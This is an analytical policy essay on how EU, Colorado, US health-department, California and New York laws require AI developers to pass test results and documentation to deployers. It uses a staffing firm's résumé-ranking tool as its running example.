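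An insurer with access to the developer's tests could help even if the firms never saw them. In the running example, the $1,000,000 improvement cuts each firm's expected loss by $20,000 a year. If the insurer lowered premiums by that amount for firms using the better model, those firms could use the savings to pay the developer for the improvement without having to judge it themselves. But the developer would first have to give the insurer access, and the insurer could not easily force it to. A few providers supply the models for most deployments, so an insurer that refused to cover their customers would have little business left.

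## Laws that require developers to inform deployers

Under a standard contract, neither the staffing firm nor its insurer can make a developer hand over test results, but the law can require it to. The European Union, Colorado and the US health department have imposed such duties, though many of these duties do not apply if the developer did not know about a use or says it never intended it.

### From the model to the staffing firm in two steps

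Under the EU's AI Act, information reaches the staffing firm in two steps. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to inform companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, in this case the integrator that sells the ranking tool, to give deployers instructions for use. The developer has no duty to inform the staffing firm directly unless the firm builds its own system on the model.

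Article 13 covers much of what the firm needs. The instructions must state the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. They must also explain how humans should oversee the tool and what changes the provider has planned in advance. If the provider later finds that the tool breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to take corrective action and, where applicable, tell deployers.

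Deployers have a legal reason to read these instructions, because Article 26 requires them to use the system as instructed. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider, so the provider should learn about failures at many firms.

The developer's own duty is weaker. Its documents must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, input and output formats, licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not error rates, test results or known failures. An integrator that asked for error rates would have to rely on the general requirement to explain capabilities and limitations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

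### What the documentation form keeps for the authorities

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's Model Documentation Form marks which details go to integrators and which go only to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

| Subject | Integrators can get | Only authorities can get |
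|---|---|---|
| Use | Intended uses, acceptable use policy, suitable types of system, technical requirements | Nothing further |
| Design | General architecture, a broad range for the model's size | Design choices and the reasons for them, a more exact size |
| Training data | Type, origin and methods of curation | How the developer selected the data, and its checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
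| Training process | Nothing | Methods, computing power and energy use |

Integrators therefore do not see the part of the form that covers the developer's checks for bias in its training data. Authorities see that part only on request, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. Even with the full form, the staffing firm would not learn how the model ranks older women, because the form has no field for such results.

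Developers that sign the code also promise to answer integrators' further questions, normally within 14 days, if the integrator needs the answer to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. This promise may help more than the form. An integrator could ask whether the developer had ever compared scores for résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. If the developer had not, it could just say so, because the code's transparency chapter does not require it to run that test.

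Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still binds both companies, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Developers have had to comply with Article 53 since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market on the earlier date. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

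The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the instructions under Article 13 and the agreements between suppliers under Article 25. An integrator can therefore already ask for a model's documents, but the staffing firm has no right to instructions until December 2027.

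It may have to wait even longer, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An integrator that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 would have a reason to avoid significant design changes, including some that might make the tool safer.

### Suppliers without a contract

Article 25(4) is meant to address the gap between the limited information in the developer's documents and the integrator's extensive duties. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the act. For the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Schnurr examined how this could work in practice. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft,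 supported or contributed to the project, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. Some of these companies supply AI to other businesses and would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty.

Article 25(4), read literally, requires a separate agreement with every supplier. Suppose 100 integrators build hiring tools on the same AI agent, which combines models from five developers. Each integrator would need six agreements, one with the agent's seller and one with each developer, for a total of 600. If the integrators dealt only with the seller, and the seller dealt with the developers, 105 would be enough.

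Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. An integrator may not know who all the developers are, and a developer may not know that its model is used in a hiring tool. Some connections arise only while the system is running, for example when an agent consults a search engine.

The chain is weak in the middle because Article 25(4) covers what suppliers owe the provider of the high-risk system but barely addresses what they owe each other. The seller of the agent would therefore depend on its own contracts with the developers, and standard API terms don't commit developers to sharing safety test results. The seller also has to recognise what matters to someone else's customers. If most of its own customers use the agent to book travel, it might consider a model's odd treatment of employment gaps too trivial to pass on.

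Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the integrator for the high-risk system. An integrator that bought API access from the developer for its hiring tool could then demand information from the developer, but if it rented the same model through a cloud company, it would have to ask the cloud company. Under this reading, a developer could reduce its duties by selling through intermediaries.

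Schnurr would let even a supplier with a direct contract refuse requests for information that the integrator does not need for a specific duty under the act, because a supplier with many customers could otherwise receive many speculative requests. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the integrator should be able to ask. That principle favours the maker of a ranking tool, since the model does most of the ranking.

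The paper's proposed list of topics fits the staffing firm's needs much better than Annex XII does. It includes average performance, how performance varies between uses, what could make it worse, and the results of any bias assessments. It also includes serious incidents in other systems that use the same model, which neither the firm nor its integrator can observe. These topics are proposals for discussion, and the Commission may recommend model contract terms but does not have to.

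Article 25 protects trade secrets, which complicates disclosure of the most useful information because suppliers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive information and assure the integrator that the supplier has managed the risk. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be harder to fit into Article 25(4), because the supplier must give it to the integrator. An assurance would be a poor substitute for actual error rates, since the integrator has to state its own tool's accuracy.

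### Ruling out high-risk uses

A supplier can sometimes avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms. Under Article 25(2), when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help the new provider comply, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. The maker of a general chatbot whose terms ruled this out could refuse to help a staffing firm that used the chatbot to rank applicants.

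Article 25(4) has no such exception, but Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses there too. Otherwise some might stop supplying for such uses, as the plastics companies did with implants. The proposed exception would not protect a supplier with a contract for the high-risk system if its marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew about and had accepted that use.

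That condition is essential because writing a prohibition takes almost no effort. But the integrator would have to prove what the supplier knew and accepted, and the supplier would have a reason to avoid involvement in customers' projects. Colorado has already enacted a similar test.

### What Colorado requires developers to hand over

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then delayed and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

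The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It expressly mentions ranking, so the staffing firm's tool is a clear example. The tool's developer must give each deployer:

- its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
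- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

Because the list is limited to what is "known", the act requires a developer to disclose what it has learned about bias but not to test for it. Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty of this kind can discourage testing. The 2024 law would have gone further. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers and required impact assessments. It would also have required developers to explain how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, and to warn known deployers within 90 days of learning that the system had probably caused discrimination. The staffing firm would then have learned of probable discrimination at other customers.

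The new law does better on updates. Developers must notify deployers within a reasonable time of any change they know or should know is likely to materially affect a model's results for the intended use, including changes to its parameters or default settings. This would cover an update that made the tool penalise career breaks more heavily, whereas OpenAI's contract might not. Public release notes are enough only if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. However, the notice can come after the change, and the developer doesn't have to keep the old version running while the deployer tests the new one.

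Developers must also tell deployers when they withhold information. This requirement appears in the act's clause on information for consumer notices, so a developer might argue that it applies only to that information. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would apply it to everything the developer has to provide. A developer could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and would have to cite its legal authority for doing so. If it withheld trade secrets, it would still have to comply with the act without revealing them.

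This would make silence easier to interpret than in Dye's argument, because the staffing firm would know from a notice that the developer has relevant information. The firm could then ask a narrower question or assume the worst.

Under the same draft, an integrator that builds on someone else's covered technology would have to make reasonable efforts to get the upstream developer's documents and pass them on. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. Schnurr recommends this chain, but it passes on only documents that the upstream developer had to write.

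### Relative fault and void indemnities

Section 6-1-1707 of the act divides fault in state-law discrimination cases according to each company's contribution to the violation. The act creates no new right to collect all the damages from one company. If an applicant wins $1,000,000 and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the tool's developer, the developer would owe $600,000 and the staffing firm $400,000, unless Colorado's existing rules make them jointly liable. The applicant could still sue the firm under federal discrimination law, where this division of fault does not apply.

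Courts will have to decide what relative fault means when a claim rests on unequal outcomes, because such a claim can succeed even if no one was careless. A developer's warnings will probably matter. Suppose a court would assign 60% of the fault to a developer that hid a known bias, but only 20% to one that had warned the firm. On a $1,000,000 claim, a developer that gave the warning would owe $200,000. One that stayed silent would owe $600,000 if the applicant could prove that it knew of the bias, and nothing otherwise, so silence would cost less on average only if the chance of proof were below one in three. The act raises that chance by requiring developers to keep change logs and notices for at least three years.

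The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for that other company's part in the discrimination. If the integrator's contract required the staffing firm to repay the integrator's $600,000 share, the firm would not have to pay. It is less clear whether the ban covers the integrator's contract with the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The ban applies to contracts between a developer and a deployer, and to contracts "for the use of" the technology the act regulates in important decisions. An integrator that resells a tool is itself a developer under the act, so its contract with the model's developer would be covered only if it were a contract "for the use of" the technology.

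The ban also prevents a developer with an excellent model from promising to cover the staffing firm's own share of fault to prove how good the model is. The developer could still offer the firm insurance, which the act expressly exempts, and the ban does not affect copyright indemnities.

### Intended uses in Colorado

A developer is liable under section 6-1-1707 only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This limit protects a developer whose customer uses a holiday-planning chatbot to reject job applicants. It also gives the developer of a general-purpose model a strong reason to say that it does not intend the model to be used for hiring.

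A developer is more likely to accept hiring as an intended use for a large customer than for a small one, because the incentive depends on how much the customer spends. A staffing firm with expected losses of $40,000 pays the developer about $160 a year to rank résumés. If the developer had to bear even 0.4% of those losses, it would lose all of that revenue. If the firm used the model throughout its business and paid $60,000 a year, its fees would exceed the whole expected loss.

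Under the section, a developer can require a deployer to indemnify it for unintended uses only if the developer has given deployers the documents the act requires. Its protection from applicants' claims over unintended uses has no such condition, so a developer that supplied no documents could lose its indemnity but keep the more valuable protection.

The clause on deployers also contains the condition, but its placement is confusing. Under the clause, a deployer remains liable for its own acts, including an unintended use if the developer complied with its duty to inform. A staffing firm that never received a statement of intended uses might argue that it should not be blamed for an unintended use. However, the clause does not clearly establish this, and the firm would still be responsible for its own decisions.

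### Reasons not to know

A component maker counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a covered tool. But the Colorado General Assembly exempted makers whose component ends up in a covered tool without their "actual knowledge". This test is demanding because it depends on what a company knew rather than what it should have known. A developer that processes a stream of résumés might still claim that it did not know what the integrator was building.

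Such a developer benefits from not asking how its model is used, because surveying customers, reviewing their traffic or discussing a hiring project with an integrator might give it the knowledge that brings it within the act. It could also learn from these steps that its model was ranking people unfairly. An integrator can defeat the exemption by writing to the developer to describe the product. But the integrator may still not get the documents, because the duty to provide them applies only if someone marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the technology for such decisions.

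A separate exemption covers chatbots and similar tools that answer consumers' questions. It applies if nobody intends or markets the tool for important decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. OpenAI's rule requiring human review of high-stakes employment decisions is narrower than this prohibition. A developer that wanted to be sure of the exemption might replace sensible advice about human review with a complete ban, leaving the staffing firm with less information about using the tool safely.

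Deployers can also benefit from ignorance. After rejecting an applicant, the staffing firm must explain how the applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Colorado General Assembly limited this duty to cases where the firm has received the necessary information from the developer. The limit is fair to a small firm that asked and got no answer, but it also gives firms less reason to complain about an uncooperative developer, because they have less to explain to applicants.

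### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general's August draft rules would reduce a deployer's benefit from not knowing how its tool works. The staffing firm would have to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision. If those reasons included a score, it would also have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The firm could hardly do this if the vendor refused to explain how the tool worked, so it would have a definite question to ask before buying the tool.

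*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, describes a revised draft of 6 October that went further. Deployers would have to name their sources of personal data, and the rules would presume that they know the sources their vendors use. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with complex supply chains and wants deployers to disclose only the source that supplied them directly. That would be easier to comply with, but it would also remove the pressure on deployers to ask vendors where their data came from.

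The October draft would also make it harder for deployers to decide that the act does not cover them, as many New York employers did under Local Law 144. It would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the tool's output about the person and then reached a result consistent with it. The staffing firm could rebut the presumption with evidence that a recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would also apply to a careful recruiter who happened to agree with the tool. This objection has some force because agreement doesn't prove influence, but the recruiter is the one who can show how they reached the decision.

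Consumer groups think the drafts are too lenient. EPIC, a privacy group, said at the attorney general's hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the required rules.

Enforcement may start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to inform, so a staffing firm that receives no documents cannot sue the developer under the act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators provided $46,190 for the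 act's first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules, including rules for any replacement law, to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that violations would carry no penalties until two weeks after the court rules on that request. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general's promise more narrowly, as one not to enforce the law against xAI. Both accounts concern the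 2024 law, so it is unclear how far the pause protects other companies under the new one.

From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the state has brought against developers and how many against deployers. Those figures will show whether enforcement reaches the developers that hold the information or falls mostly on deployers that lack it.

### Source attributes in hospital software

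American hospitals have already worked under two federal rules that together placed duties on developers and deployers. One is an anti-discrimination rule that the health department issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals and other health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

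The second rule, HTI-1, requires software companies to supply much of the information a hospital would need to do this. It applies to government-certified patient record systems, and hospitals that do not use certified systems can lose Medicare payments. Since January 2025, these systems have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the system's maker supplies. They include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, how its developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in tests.

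*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong and colleagues, shows why hospitals wanted this. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan to test a tool meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool came from Epic Systems, the largest US seller of patient record systems. It gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in the developer's own information. Chance would give 50%. At the alert level Wong and colleagues studied, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

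HTI-1 has two large gaps. First, a software company can mark some attributes as unavailable, including those on tests at outside hospitals, so the rule does not guarantee that anyone ran the kind of test that Wong and colleagues did. Second, the company has to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplies itself. For another developer's tool, it has to provide a place to record them, which may stay empty unless the hospital persuades that developer to help.

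In December 2025 the office that wrote HTI-1 proposed removing the source attributes requirement as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The proposal did not end the requirement, since that takes a final rule, and it did not change hospitals' anti-discrimination duty. If the office adopts the change as proposed, hospitals will still have to look for biased tools, but their software suppliers will no longer have to show them the source attributes. A hospital might then have a better argument that modest efforts to find bias were reasonable.

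There is little public evidence of how often hospitals use the source attributes, and the best national survey predates them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2023 and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 79% got models from the company that supplied their patient records system. Only 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Many hospitals were therefore relying on what the supplier told them, but the survey does not show whether better information would have changed what they did. Even if few clinicians open the attributes, they could still be useful, because a purchasing committee could read them once and choose a safer tool for everyone.

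### Public reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) require developers of the most advanced models to report to the public and the state. Both laws mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and, under SB 53, a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

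SB 53 gives the staffing firm a few useful facts. For each new advanced model, the developer must report the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, its release date, the languages it supports, and a way to contact the developer. A firm that screens applicants in Polish could learn that the developer does not list Polish as a supported language. But the developer does not have to report how the model treats job applicants, and it can include the required facts in the system cards it already publishes.

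Incident reports are even less useful. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office and 72 hours to report one to New York. Years of biased rankings at 100 staffing firms would not normally count as a critical incident under either law. California also exempts the individual reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

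If a developer's public report in California names hiring as an intended use, an applicant or a staffing firm in Colorado could still cite the report in court to show that the developer shares the liability. The developer's lawyers will know this when they write the report, and a developer that does not want the liability can leave hiring out or prohibit it. The staffing firm would then at least find out before buying the tool that hiring is not a listed use.
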